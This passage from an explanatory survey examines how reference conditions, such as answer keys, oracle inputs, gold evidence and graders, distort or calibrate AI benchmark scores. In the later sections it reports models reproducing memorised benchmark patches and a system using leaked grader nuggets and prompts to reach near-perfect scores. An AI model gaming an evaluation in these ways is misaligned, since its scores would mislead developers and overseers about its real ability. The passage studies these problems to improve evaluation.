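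A signal from the answer key can still be useful in an experiment. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small language models, uses it as a test of sufficiency, on the grounds that "failure with oracle access implies failure without it." This inference is reasonable in practice, because a model that cannot fix an answer after being told it is wrong is unlikely to succeed when it must also find the error. Success with the signal does not imply success without it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses the key to select problems that a model got wrong, then compares corrections of structured and unstructured reasoning. Both versions receive the same help, so the difference between their scores is informative even though neither score predicts performance in deployment.

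### When real users can supply the feedback

In deployment, people and tools often do tell a model that it has failed. For example, a programmer can run tests and paste in the error message. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using such feedback wherever it is valid.

Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seq@K* that benchmarks should measure how well models use feedback. Their score is the share of tasks that a model solves within K attempts when it receives feedback after each failure. Models vary in this ability. On HumanEval Pro, a set of programming tasks, the best and worst models were 10.8 points apart with five independent attempts, and 51.7 points apart when each failure came with details of the failed tests.

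How realistic this is depends on who would write the feedback. Test messages can reveal the expected output, and some of the models that wrote critiques for Yen and colleagues were given the grading criteria. A client who has written tests for a program could provide similar information, but a visitor who wants to know when the Tarnbeck baths reopened could not. Yen and colleagues say that the score has a definite meaning only when the type of feedback is specified.

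Real feedback may also add less than it seems to. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, studied mathematical proofs in Lean, whose checker is available in real use. They gave models four attempts at each problem and compared showing the model an earlier failed proof and its error message with having it start again from the beginning.

| Model | Problems | Solved by starting again | Solved with failed proof and error |
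|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 167 | 45 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 137 | 34 | 12 |

The difference for Qwen is too small to mean much, but the one for DeepSeek-Prover is large. Including a failed proof in the prompt seems to make a model more likely to repeat it. DeepSeek-Prover copied its own failed proof in 61% of attempts when it was given only that proof. Both models are fairly small, and larger ones may use error messages better. Even with a working checker, though, a correction loop may not be worth running, because the same checker can pick a correct proof out of several fresh attempts.

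Imperfect feedback can still be useful. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models checked 1,920 worked solutions for defects. It flagged 372 of the 384 wrong solutions, but also 505 right ones. When the original model retried the flagged solutions using the panel's detailed comments, it corrected 48.7% of the wrong ones and made 3.6% of the right ones wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 80.0% to 88.5%. This result already includes the harm from false alarms, so if such a panel works without the answer key, a user could hope for a similar gain.

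### Choosing settings on the test domain

In domain generalization, the validation set cannot resemble the test set, because the test domain is supposed to be unseen. If a classifier has to work on sketches, tuning it on validation photographs may select the wrong settings.

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured how much it helps to choose models using images from the test domain. They tested nine training algorithms on seven datasets, with 20 random combinations of settings each time, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They selected among the networks using held-out images from either the training domains or the test domain. Test-domain selection raised accuracy by about two points on average, but the gain varied widely.

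| Algorithm | Data | Selected on training domains | Selected on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | All seven datasets | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| IRM | All seven datasets | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| ERM | Colored MNIST only | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | Colored MNIST only | 51.8% | 70.2% |

ERM (empirical risk minimization) is ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training images. IRM (invariant risk minimization) is meant to make a model rely on features that have the same relationship to the label in every training domain. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose colour helps predict the label in training but is misleading in the test. A classifier that uses colour scores well on validation images from the training domains, so those scores don't show which settings make IRM ignore colour. The 70.2% is evidence that such settings exist, but developers can't find them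 without the test domain. Colored MNIST accounts for about 85% of IRM's average gain.

The table also shows how selecting settings differently for each method can produce a false result. A researcher who selected IRM's settings on the test domain and ERM's on the training domains would report a 2.2-point gain for IRM (69.2 against 67.0). When both methods' settings are selected on the training domains, IRM is one point behind. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn against comparisons that mix selection methods. They recommend that "researchers should disclaim any oracle-selection results as such" and state how they limited access to the test domain, since a developer with unlimited access could train on it.

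They limited themselves to one look at the test domain for each combination of settings, always at the end of training. This limit can make the result pessimistic, because an earlier checkpoint or a combination beyond the twenty they tried might have done better.

Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *WOODS*, tried a different restriction, using time series such as brain recordings. When they used the test domain to choose a model, they considered only one checkpoint for each combination of settings, the one that had done best on the training domains. Average accuracy on five real datasets still rose by 0.6 to 2.6 points, depending on the algorithm, so the restriction did not remove the advantage.

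When settings were selected on the test domain using the final checkpoint, IRM averaged 54% across three artificial datasets and ERM averaged 24%. IRM's average was only slightly above chance, which is 50% because the task has two possible answers. When settings were selected on the training domains, every algorithm scored about 10%, because all of them had learned the misleading clue.

A more successful idea is to use one choice of settings for several test domains. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defined the leak as the gap in accuracy between selecting settings on the test domain and selecting them on the training domains. The leak ranged from 0.07 to 1.26 points across four groups of domains with one test domain at a time, and it shrank by 35% to 79% when a single choice had to suit three test domains together. Even a leak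 of less than a point matters in this field, since only 1.3 points separated second place from sixth on the older leaderboard the paper examined.

They are also concerned about a leak that no selection rule can prevent. Most of these classifiers start from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, some of which resemble the test images. On the OfficeHome dataset, training only the last layer of such a network scored 67.9%, while training all of it scored 65.5%. This suggests that much of the performance came from ImageNet rather than the training domains. Yu and colleagues recommend starting from networks trained without labels, or from scratch where the dataset is large enough.

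### The heart model that needed the true phase

*When Oracle Conditioning Misleads Deployment* (Cao, Pham and Pham, 2026) studies networks that outline the parts of the heart in ultrasound images. The heart's shape depends on its phase, which is how far it is through a contraction. Cao and colleagues number the phase from 0, when the main pumping chamber is full, to 0.4, when it has finished contracting. The phase is available in the benchmark because annotators have marked the frames at both ends, but software in a clinic would have to estimate it from the image.

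Their networks make this estimate in a first pass, which assumes a phase of 0, and use it to draw the outlines in a second pass. Cao and colleagues tested each network with the true phase, the estimated phase, and a phase drawn at random between 0 and 0.4. They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals twice the area shared by the network's region and the annotators' region, divided by the sum of the two regions' areas.

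| Test data | Network | True phase | Estimated phase | Random phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMUS, 50 patients | Phase input only | 0.906 | 0.899 | 0.903 |
| CAMUS, 50 patients | Strong phase-matching penalty | 0.906 | 0.264 | 0.038 |
| CAMUS, 50 patients | Weak penalty and safeguards | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.910 |
| EchoNet-Dynamic, 1,276 videos | Phase input only | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.920 |
| EchoNet-Dynamic, 1,276 videos | Strong phase-matching penalty | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.160 |
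| EchoNet-Dynamic, 1,276 videos | Weak penalty and safeguards | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.922 |

The network that collapsed was trained with a strong penalty that pushed its outlines for different patients to agree whenever their phases matched. Cao and colleagues also chose its checkpoint by its validation score with the true phase. They built the network as a stress test and do not propose it for clinical use.

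They trained this version three times on CAMUS, from different random starting points. All three runs depended on a correct phase, scoring well with the true phase and very badly with a random one. Only one run's score fell severely with the estimated phase, so the fall from 0.906 to 0.264 is a possible outcome of this kind of training but not the usual one.

The random-phase test can reveal that dependence, but it doesn't predict how much worse the network would do in a clinic, since real estimates are not random numbers. The test's value is clearest on EchoNet-Dynamic, the second dataset, where the score of the network with the strong penalty barely worsened with the estimated phase. That network would therefore pass an ordinary deployment test, but its score of 0.160 with a random phase suggests that it might fail if the estimates got worse, for example on an unfamiliar scanner. Cao and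 colleagues did not test that case.

On the CAMUS validation data, the network that collapsed and the one with phase input only had nearly the same average error in estimated phase (0.195 and 0.194). Both errors are large, at nearly half the full range. But using the estimate lowered the Dice score by 0.585 for the first network and by only 0.004 for the second, so a bad estimator does not explain the collapse.

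The most effective remedy was to weaken the penalty. Cutting it to a fifth, with no other change, raised the validation score with the estimated phase from 0.316 to 0.894. The other safeguards were to add noise to the phase during training, to hide it some of the time, and to choose checkpoints by their score with the estimated phase. With a weak penalty, choosing checkpoints by the true phase gave 0.893 and choosing by the estimated phase gave 0.897, so the choice hardly mattered. Cao and colleagues did not test the strong penalty with checkpoints chosen by the estimated phase, so it is unclear whether that rule alone would have prevented the collapse. Every version except the network that failed was trained only once.

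The safeguards worked largely by making the networks' output depend very little on phase. On CAMUS, the safeguarded network did as well with a random phase as with an estimated one. A similar network with no phase input scored 0.906, and nnU-Net, a standard segmentation system that also doesn't use phase, scored 0.916. The study therefore offers little reason to supply the phase, and leaving it out may be the simplest remedy.

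Doctors use the outlines to calculate the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the chamber pumps out with each beat, but good outlines did not guarantee good measurements either. The network that collapsed gave unusable values for 14 of the 50 CAMUS patients and was wrong by an average of 39.2 percentage points for the rest. Two safeguarded networks had average errors of 9.2 and 9.4 points, no better than the 8.4 points of the network without phase input. Even this check used full and contracted frames identified by the annotators, so it was still partly a reference condition.

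### Inflated scores and bad choices

If using the answer key added five points to every model's score, developers would expect too much of the winner but would still pick the best model. They could pick the wrong one if the key helped some models more than others.

Write o(m) for model m's score with the key and d(m) for its score without it. If developers choose the model c with the highest o, then

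inflation = o(c) − d(c)

cost of the choice = max d(m) − d(c).

On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 scored 89.7% and GPT-4 scored 85.5% when the answer key ended the loop, so a developer going by those figures would choose GPT-3.5. Without the key, the same loop gave 41.8% for GPT-3.5 and 80.0% for GPT-4. The key had inflated GPT-3.5's score by 47.9 points, and the developer would lose 38.2 points of accuracy by choosing it over GPT-4. GPT-4 answered only a sample of the questions, so its exact scores are less certain, but sampling error could not explain a 38.2-point gap.

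The comparison between IRM and ERM is a milder case. IRM leads ERM by 0.3 points under test-domain selection but trails it by 1.0 under training-domain selection. The inflation is 3.2 points, but wrongly choosing IRM loses only 1.0 point.

In the heart study, the network that collapsed scored 0.906 when given the true phase, the same as the network without phase input. A developer who saw only those two scores would have no reason to avoid the network that falls to 0.264 in use.

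Developers can also end up choosing a worse model if they test without information that real users would supply. Yen and colleagues simulated a developer who tests several models on ten HumanEval Pro tasks, then uses the winner with feedback from failed tests. The chosen model solved an average of 70.8% of new tasks when the developer compared models on five independent attempts, and 96.8% when the comparison used three attempts with feedback. The trial with feedback also cost about a fifth less to run.

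## What can the correct answer reveal about a benchmark and its grader?

A gold answer submitted as a response should pass, so a failure points to a fault in the benchmark. The item may be broken, the environment may lack something the solution needs, or the grader may be too strict.

A pass is weaker evidence, because a grader that accepts everything would also accept the gold answer. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for people who write Terminal-Bench tasks, therefore requires automatic checks that the tests pass after the reference solution runs and fail when an agent does nothing.

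SWE-bench builds a similar pair of checks into each item. Some tests fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Others pass both before and after the fix, to check that the fix broke nothing else.

### Solutions that stop working

A reference solution can pass when a benchmark comes out and fail months later. According to the UK AI Security Institute's description of the benchmark, *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, people and language models reviewed every task to make sure it was solvable. The maintainers still had to repair 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1, which Terminal-Bench (2026) announced in May. Nine tasks had relied on outside resources that later changed. Eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach, either the reference solution or a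 leading model's, to finish consistently. One successful run of the reference solution could miss both problems.

These defects lowered scores but barely affected the ranking. *Benchmarks as Software* compared 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.96. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that no task remains unsolved and that the top score in September 2026 was 87.4%.

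Testers can also leave out tasks that do not work on their own machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* excludes 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its infrastructure. Some need network access, for example, and others specify software versions that are incompatible with the project. Agents have solved 11 of the 16 on another set-up, so most of these tasks are probably sound and fail because of Epoch's set-up.

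The exclusion makes little difference to most scores. GPT-5 Mini's result on the official leaderboard would drop from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible effect is 3.2 points, for a model that solved all the other tasks and none of the excluded ones. But developers have excluded different numbers of tasks, with OpenAI testing GPT-5 on 477 and Anthropic testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, so small differences between published scores may partly reflect the choice of tasks.

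### Faults that the gold answer cannot expose

The gold answer is a poor test of a grader built around it. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the developers' patch adds a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name even though the issue description never mentions it. The developers' patch passes, but a working fix that uses any other name fails.

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious problems in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). The tests demanded particular implementation details in 35.5% of the reviewed tasks and checked for features that the description did not request in 18.8%. OpenAI chose these tasks because a model struggled with them, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But the 82 tasks are already 16% of the benchmark.

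The reference solution may also solve a different problem from the one in the instructions. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis problems, whose instructions are to analyse a file of heart recordings called `ecg_1000hz.csv`. The reference solution reads another file, `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. The grader compares an agent's output with that of the reference solution, so the reference passes and an agent that follows the instructions may fail. Tu and colleagues found this by having language models compare the instructions, solution, grader and environment with one another. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 such defects, all of which human reviewers had missed over several rounds of review.

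Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, applied a similar method to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Their auditing agent reported major problems, including wrong gold answers, in 25.7% of the tasks. That figure is uncertain because the agent makes mistakes. When the researchers checked 11 of its findings on Terminal-Bench 2 by hand, they fully confirmed 73%.

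### When maintainers reject the accepted patch

The gold answer can also calibrate human graders. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers from three of SWE-bench Verified's projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into its project. METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches without identifying them. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68%.

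Many of the rejections seem to have been close calls, since the maintainers rated the human patches, on average, as about 90% of the way to being acceptable. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the human patches' rate of 68%. For example, if the maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate would be 50%. The automated tests accept all the human patches, so the test scores needed no adjustment.

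The models' average score on the automated tests was 34.9 points above the maintainers' raw acceptance rate and 24.2 points above the adjusted one. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Adjusting for the human patches therefore explains less than a third of the gap between tests and maintainers. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not treat the rest of the gap as evidence of a fundamental limit on their ability.

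Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from 47 patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%, which would put the model in the example between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars leave out this uncertainty. Maintainers may also have recognised some human patches from the project's history. If that made them more likely to accept those patches, the baseline is too high and the models' adjusted rates are too low.

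### Grading a human-written summary

*Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* presents CRUX, a framework whose human-written summaries allow a similar check on a grader of long reports. A language model turns each summary into sub-questions, and a language-model grader decides how many of them a text answers. The table gives the percentage answered on the two datasets.

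| Text that the grader scored | DUC | Multi-News |
|---|---|---|
| Model's report, no passages | 26.7 | 21.4 |
| Model's report, best retrieval method tried | 44.6 | 46.4 |
| Model's report, gold passages | 64.6 | 61.8 |
| Human-written summary | 95.3 | 94.1 |

The last row checks the questions and the grader. The questions came from the summary, so the summary should answer almost all of them, and it does. Most of the shortfall in the 64.6 therefore seems to come from the writing stage, where a model with 8 billion parameters had to turn the passages into a report of limited length. Without the last row, the 64.6 could also mean that the grader rejects a third of good answers.

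The check is somewhat generous because the questions probably share wording with the summary. The same points could be harder for the grader to recognise in a report that words them differently. In a small comparison using 30 reports, though, the grader's scores correlated well with people's judgements.

### An audit of a memory benchmark

Someone has to work out the answers again from the evidence to find errors in the answer key, such as the mistaken 1935 for the Tarnbeck baths. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), published in the company's own newsletter, did this for LoCoMo, a widely used benchmark of memory for long conversations. It found errors in 99 of 1,540 gold answers, or 6.4%.

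Some of the errors are clear-cut. One gold answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation mentions only "this beauty", with a photo caption describing a red sports car. The model appears only in the search phrase annotators used to find the photo, and memory systems do not receive that phrase. In another item, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, but the answer key gives the date of the Sunday. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong person.

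An independent check found nearly the same error rate. For *LazyMem* (2026), which presents a competing memory system, three experts reviewed the grades of 12 methods on 314 LoCoMo questions. They found that 19 of the gold answers (6.1%) were wrong.

Penfield Labs also tested the grader, GPT-4o-mini, by submitting deliberately wrong answers to all 1,540 questions. The grader accepted 62.81% of vague answers that named the right topic without giving any details, but it rejected about 89% of answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date. No whole number of answers out of 1,540 gives 62.81%, so that figure may be an average over repeated runs.

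The grader's instructions probably explain much of this leniency. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) reprints a LoCoMo grading prompt that tells the model to be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer".

*LazyMem* found the opposite problem. It used a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the grader, with the benchmark's official prompt. The grader made 294 errors in 3,768 grades, and 293 of them were rejections of right answers. Going by the published scores, it accepted about 88% of right answers and almost no wrong ones. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the grading models were different, the prompts may have been too, and real memory systems may seldom give the vague answers that Penfield Labs wrote. But they do show that an audit of one grading model may not apply to another, even on the same benchmark.

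### Correcting a score for grader errors

Testers who know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake can correct the overall score. Let r be the share of right answers that it accepts and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

observed score = true score × r + (1 − true score) × w,

which rearranges to

true score = (observed score − w) / (r − w).

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and a system's observed score is 80%. The true score is (0.80 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or about 82%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 824 are right and 176 are wrong. The grader accepts about 782 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones, for a total of 800.

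*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. METR's division by 68% is the same formula with w set to zero.

Correcting for grader errors can raise or lower a score. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true score is two thirds. A system with a true score of 30% would appear to score 35.5%, and one with a true score of 90% would appear to score 86.5%. An imperfect grader therefore tends to make strong and weak systems look more alike.

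The formula requires a grader that gives only two verdicts and accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Testers must also estimate r and w from a sample of responses that people have graded correctly. Gold answers alone are not enough to estimate r, because a grader will nearly always accept the key's own wording. The sample must include both right answers as real systems word them and the kinds of wrong answers those systems give.

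Estimating r and w from a small sample leaves the corrected score uncertain. If testers used 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and the system answered 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected score would run from about 77% to 88%, a range wider than the two-point correction itself.

The weakest assumption is that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on every system. It failed in the *LazyMem* audit, where the grader accepted about 94% of right answers from a system called NanoMemory but only 80% of those from another, LightMem.

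| LoCoMo score | NanoMemory | LightMem | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the grader | 68% | 47% | 21 |
| Corrected with the average rate for all systems | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| After experts checked each grade | 72% | 58% | 14 |

The shared correction made the gap between the two systems less accurate than no correction. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions and found that a shared correction even put the weaker one ahead with high confidence. For one of the graders in that test, r − w was only 0.09 on one model's answers, compared with 0.38 on the other's. The correction divides by r − w, so such a small value greatly magnifies any error in the estimates. Fiedler recommends measuring r − w separately for each model before relying on a corrected comparison.

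### When a system has the grader's secrets

Testers hope for a near-perfect score when they submit the gold answer themselves. When a system under test gets one, it may have had access to the same information. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much that access could help. The task was to write reports with citations in response to 19 requests. For each request, human assessors had listed about 10 to 20 "nuggets", or factual questions with their correct answers. A language model graded the reports by checking how many nuggets they covered and whether the cited documents supported each sentence.

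The researchers' own system, Crucible, normally predicts the important questions, then looks for sentences that answer them. In the leak experiment, it received the assessors' nuggets instead. The share of nuggets covered by its reports rose by 44% to 59%. When Crucible also used the grader's own prompts to discard sentences that would fail, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four of the study's measures.

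Dietz and colleagues do not regard these scores as real achievements. They compared two reports, one written with the inside information and one without, and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts, though one of them found the citations more trustworthy in the report that used the information. One comparison cannot show how much of the gain was real, but it gives no sign of an improvement as large as the scores suggest.

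Such a leak can happen without cheating. Crucible guessed one nugget without seeing the key, a question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a particular plaintiff. Guessing should be easier on benchmarks where a language model drafts the nuggets, because a system that uses a similar model may draft similar ones. Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation, in which developers submit their systems to a platform that keeps the nuggets and prompts secret.

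### Scores that are too high

Errors in the answer key limit how well an honest system can score. On LoCoMo, the answers of a system that got every question right would differ from the key on 99 questions, so Penfield Labs puts the maximum score at 93.6%. The actual limit is slightly higher because the grader misses about 11% of specific discrepancies. It would probably accept about 11 of the 99 answers, raising the score to 94.3%.

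If a system scored 96%, the grader would have accepted 1,478 of its answers, including at least 37 to questions where the key is wrong. The system might have given vague answers that a lenient grader accepted, made the same mistakes as the annotators, or seen the key during training or in its memory. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened, but in each case the score overstates how well the system remembers conversations.

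The grader correction can also signal a problem. In the worked example, even a perfect system would score only 95% on average, so the correction would turn an observed score of 98% into an impossible 103.5%. Chance could explain a small excess on a short test. Otherwise, the grader must treat this system's answers differently from those in the calibration sample, as it might if the system repeated the answer key's wording.

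OpenAI investigated such a warning sign when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's researchers had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that for some tasks, each could reproduce the developers' patch or specific details of the task description. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

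## When is the distance to a reference a meaningful score?

A system that scores 0.60 when the reference condition scores 0.90 is 0.30 short of the reference. Whether it has done well depends on what it would have scored anyway. The recovered fraction takes this into account:

recovered fraction = (system − baseline) / (reference − baseline).

Suppose two systems both score 0.60 and the reference scores 0.90. The first has a baseline of 0.10, so it has gained 0.50 of a possible 0.80, a fraction of 0.625. The second has a baseline of 0.50, so it has gained 0.10 of a possible 0.40, a fraction of 0.25. If the baseline is the no-evidence score, the second model could already answer many of the questions without the text, so the text contributed less. Someone who just wants correct answers has no reason to prefer either system.

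Two systems with the same gain can also recover different fractions of the possible gain. A gain of 0.30 is 75% of a possible gain of 0.40, but only 37.5% of a possible gain of 0.80.

### Four conditions on the same questions

Calculating the fraction requires three scores from the same model on the same questions. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, by Haizhou Xia, gets these scores by testing each model with no evidence, the full text, retrieved passages and gold evidence. The instructions, answer format and scoring stay the same throughout, and the randomness setting stays at zero.

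Five open-weight models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, each answered 900 questions under the four conditions, for a total of 18,000 predictions. A program generated 200 of the questions and hid their evidence in texts of up to 16,000 tokens. The other 700 came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The retriever matched words and returned three short chunks. The table gives F1 scores for the wording of the answers, averaged across the five models, and the fractions calculated from those averages.

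| Questions | No evidence | Full text | Retrieved chunks | Gold evidence | Recovered by full text | Recovered by retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated (200) | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 60% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (200) | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 81% | 56% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (500) | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 57% | 25% |

All five models did better with retrieved chunks on the generated questions and better with the full text on the other two sets. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the models scored 0.39 with retrieval, only 0.12 more than they scored from the question alone. Xia's explanation is that the retriever often missed one of the facts that a question needed. A stronger retriever that returned 16 chunks raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on that set from 0.378 to 0.468, still below the 0.549 the model reached with the full text.

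The weak full-text results on the generated questions may have occurred because only the end of each text reached the models. In a further test on 3,200 such questions, Qwen3-14B recovered 98% of the possible gain from texts of 4,000 tokens, 62% at 8,000, 30% at 16,000 and 15% at 32,000. In the longest texts, it recovered all of the gain when the evidence was in the last tenth, about half when it was in the tenth before that, and none when it was earlier. Xia interprets this as difficulty in using evidence from long inputs. But the same pattern would also appear if the model received only about the last 5,000 tokens, since 62% of 8,000, 30% of 16,000 and 15% of 32,000 are all between 4,800 and 5,000. The other two models declined in much the same way.

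The software was set to accept 32,768 tokens, so a cut-off at 5,000 would have been a fault. The scores alone cannot show whether a cut-off happened, but a record of how many tokens each model processed would. A recovered fraction measures how much of the gain was lost, but not where.

Xia calls the gold evidence "an isolated-evidence reference, not a guaranteed ceiling", because annotators may leave out helpful text. On the generated questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored higher with retrieved chunks (0.975) than with gold evidence (0.903).

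A low reference score can also make a model look good. With the full text of the generated questions, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B scored nearly the same (0.538 and 0.526). But Qwen2.5-14B recovered 60% of its possible gain and Qwen3-14B only 52%, mainly because Qwen3-14B had a higher reference score, 0.995 with gold evidence. Measured against that score, Qwen2.5-14B would have recovered 54%. Xia therefore treats the fraction recovered as a diagnosis of one model on one task.

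### Zero, negative and tiny denominators

The fraction is undefined if the reference equals the baseline and misleading if the reference is lower. Xia calculated it separately for groups of similar questions and averaged the results. The 200 HotpotQA questions formed 38 groups. For each of the three main models, gold evidence scored no higher than no evidence in nine or ten groups, all of which contained comparison questions. Across the ten groups for Qwen3-14B, the average scores were 0.742 with no evidence, 0.729 with the full text, 0.825 with retrieved chunks and 0.703 with gold evidence.

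The denominator is therefore 0.703 − 0.742, or −0.039. Retrieval raised the score by 0.083, but its recovered fraction is −2.1. The full text lowered the score by 0.013, yet it appears to have recovered a third of the possible gain.

Xia sensibly leaves such groups out of the average, but the average then describes only the groups in which gold evidence helped. Which groups those are depends partly on chance, because the ten excluded groups held only 16 questions between them, and one different answer could have changed whether a group was included. The excluded groups also differ between models. For these reasons the paper also reports plain scores over all the questions, which support the same ranking of full text and retrieval.

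How scores are averaged can matter as much as the exclusions. For Gemma3-12B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the full text gets 0.37 when averaged over groups and 0.48 when calculated from the overall scores. With the stronger retriever, retrieval's plain score is 5.5 points below the full text's (0.482 versus 0.537), but its group average of 0.36 makes it seem to have caught up.

Clipping, which reports any fraction above 1 as 1 and any fraction below 0 as 0, hides other problems. If one group has a fraction of 0.5 and another has 1.5, clipping lowers their average from 1.0 to 0.75. If the values are −0.5 and 0.5, clipping raises the average from 0 to 0.25. For the case where Qwen2.5-14B did better with retrieved chunks than with gold evidence, Xia publishes both the unclipped fraction, 1.08, and the clipped group average, 0.98. A reader who saw only the clipped figure would think that retrieval had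 fallen just short of the reference.

A small positive denominator is harder to notice because the result can look perfectly ordinary. Write F for the recovered fraction, s, r and b for the system, reference and baseline scores, and σ for the standard error of each. If the three errors are independent,

standard error of F ≈ √(σₛ² + F²σᵣ² + (1 − F)²σ_b²) / (r − b).

The table applies this to scores that each come from a separate sample of 500 questions.

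| Baseline | System | Reference | Recovered fraction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.625 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.50 | about 1.1 |

In the last row, the system could have recovered the whole gap or made things worse. Using the same questions in all three conditions usually reduces the error, but when the gap is only two points, changing a handful of answers can still change the fraction substantially. The formula is unreliable when the true gap could be zero, and the three scores are then more informative than the fraction.

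### From the single best solver to the virtual best

In algorithm selection, the baseline is the single best solver and the reference is the virtual best solver, which picks the right algorithm for every problem. According to Zhang and colleagues, competitions scale entrants' scores to the interval between the two. Some papers report the share of the gap that a selector closed and others report the share that remains, so a score of 0.1 may be very poor or very good.

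The share of the gap that a router closes depends heavily on the reference. In LLMRouterBench, the best router closed 17% of the gap between the best single model and the any-correct reference (3.9 of 23.6 points). The same router closed 76% of the gap (3.9 of 5.1 points) when the reference was the score from using test results to choose one model for each dataset. The 76% suggests that the router achieved most of the gain available from recognising the general topic. The any-correct reference also includes gains that no router could have foreseen, and if noise inflates this reference, the share closed is even lower.

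The fraction of the gap closed also depends on the scale of the scores. Xia shows that multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the fraction unchanged. Other changes of scale alter it. Suppose the single best solver takes 100 seconds, a selector takes 20 and the virtual best takes 10. The selector has saved 80 of a possible 90 seconds, or 89%. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold speed-up counts equally, it has closed only 70% of the gap. Zhang and colleagues convert running times and other results to a scale from 0 to 1 that keeps the algorithms in the same order on each problem, and they note that the sizes of their gaps hold only on that scale.

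They also use a related ratio for two-step selectors, the share of an apparent lead that disappears when the system has to make both choices itself. The ratio is about 0.4 on PROTEUS-2014, where most of the lead survived, and about 1.09 on TabRepo, where one version's lead became a small deficit. Values above 1 matter most here because they mean the apparent winner lost, and clipping them to 1 would make those losses look like ties.

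### Performance gap recovered

Alignment researchers use the same ratio to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small model. They trained it on correct labels and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then trained a much stronger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels and called its score the strong ceiling. Their measure is

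performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

A student would score 0 if it copied its supervisor exactly, mistakes included, and 1 if it did as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

The students were models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language datasets, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. They recovered only about 10% when learning to predict which of ChatGPT's responses people prefer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, training the student to trust its own confident predictions raised the median share recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%.

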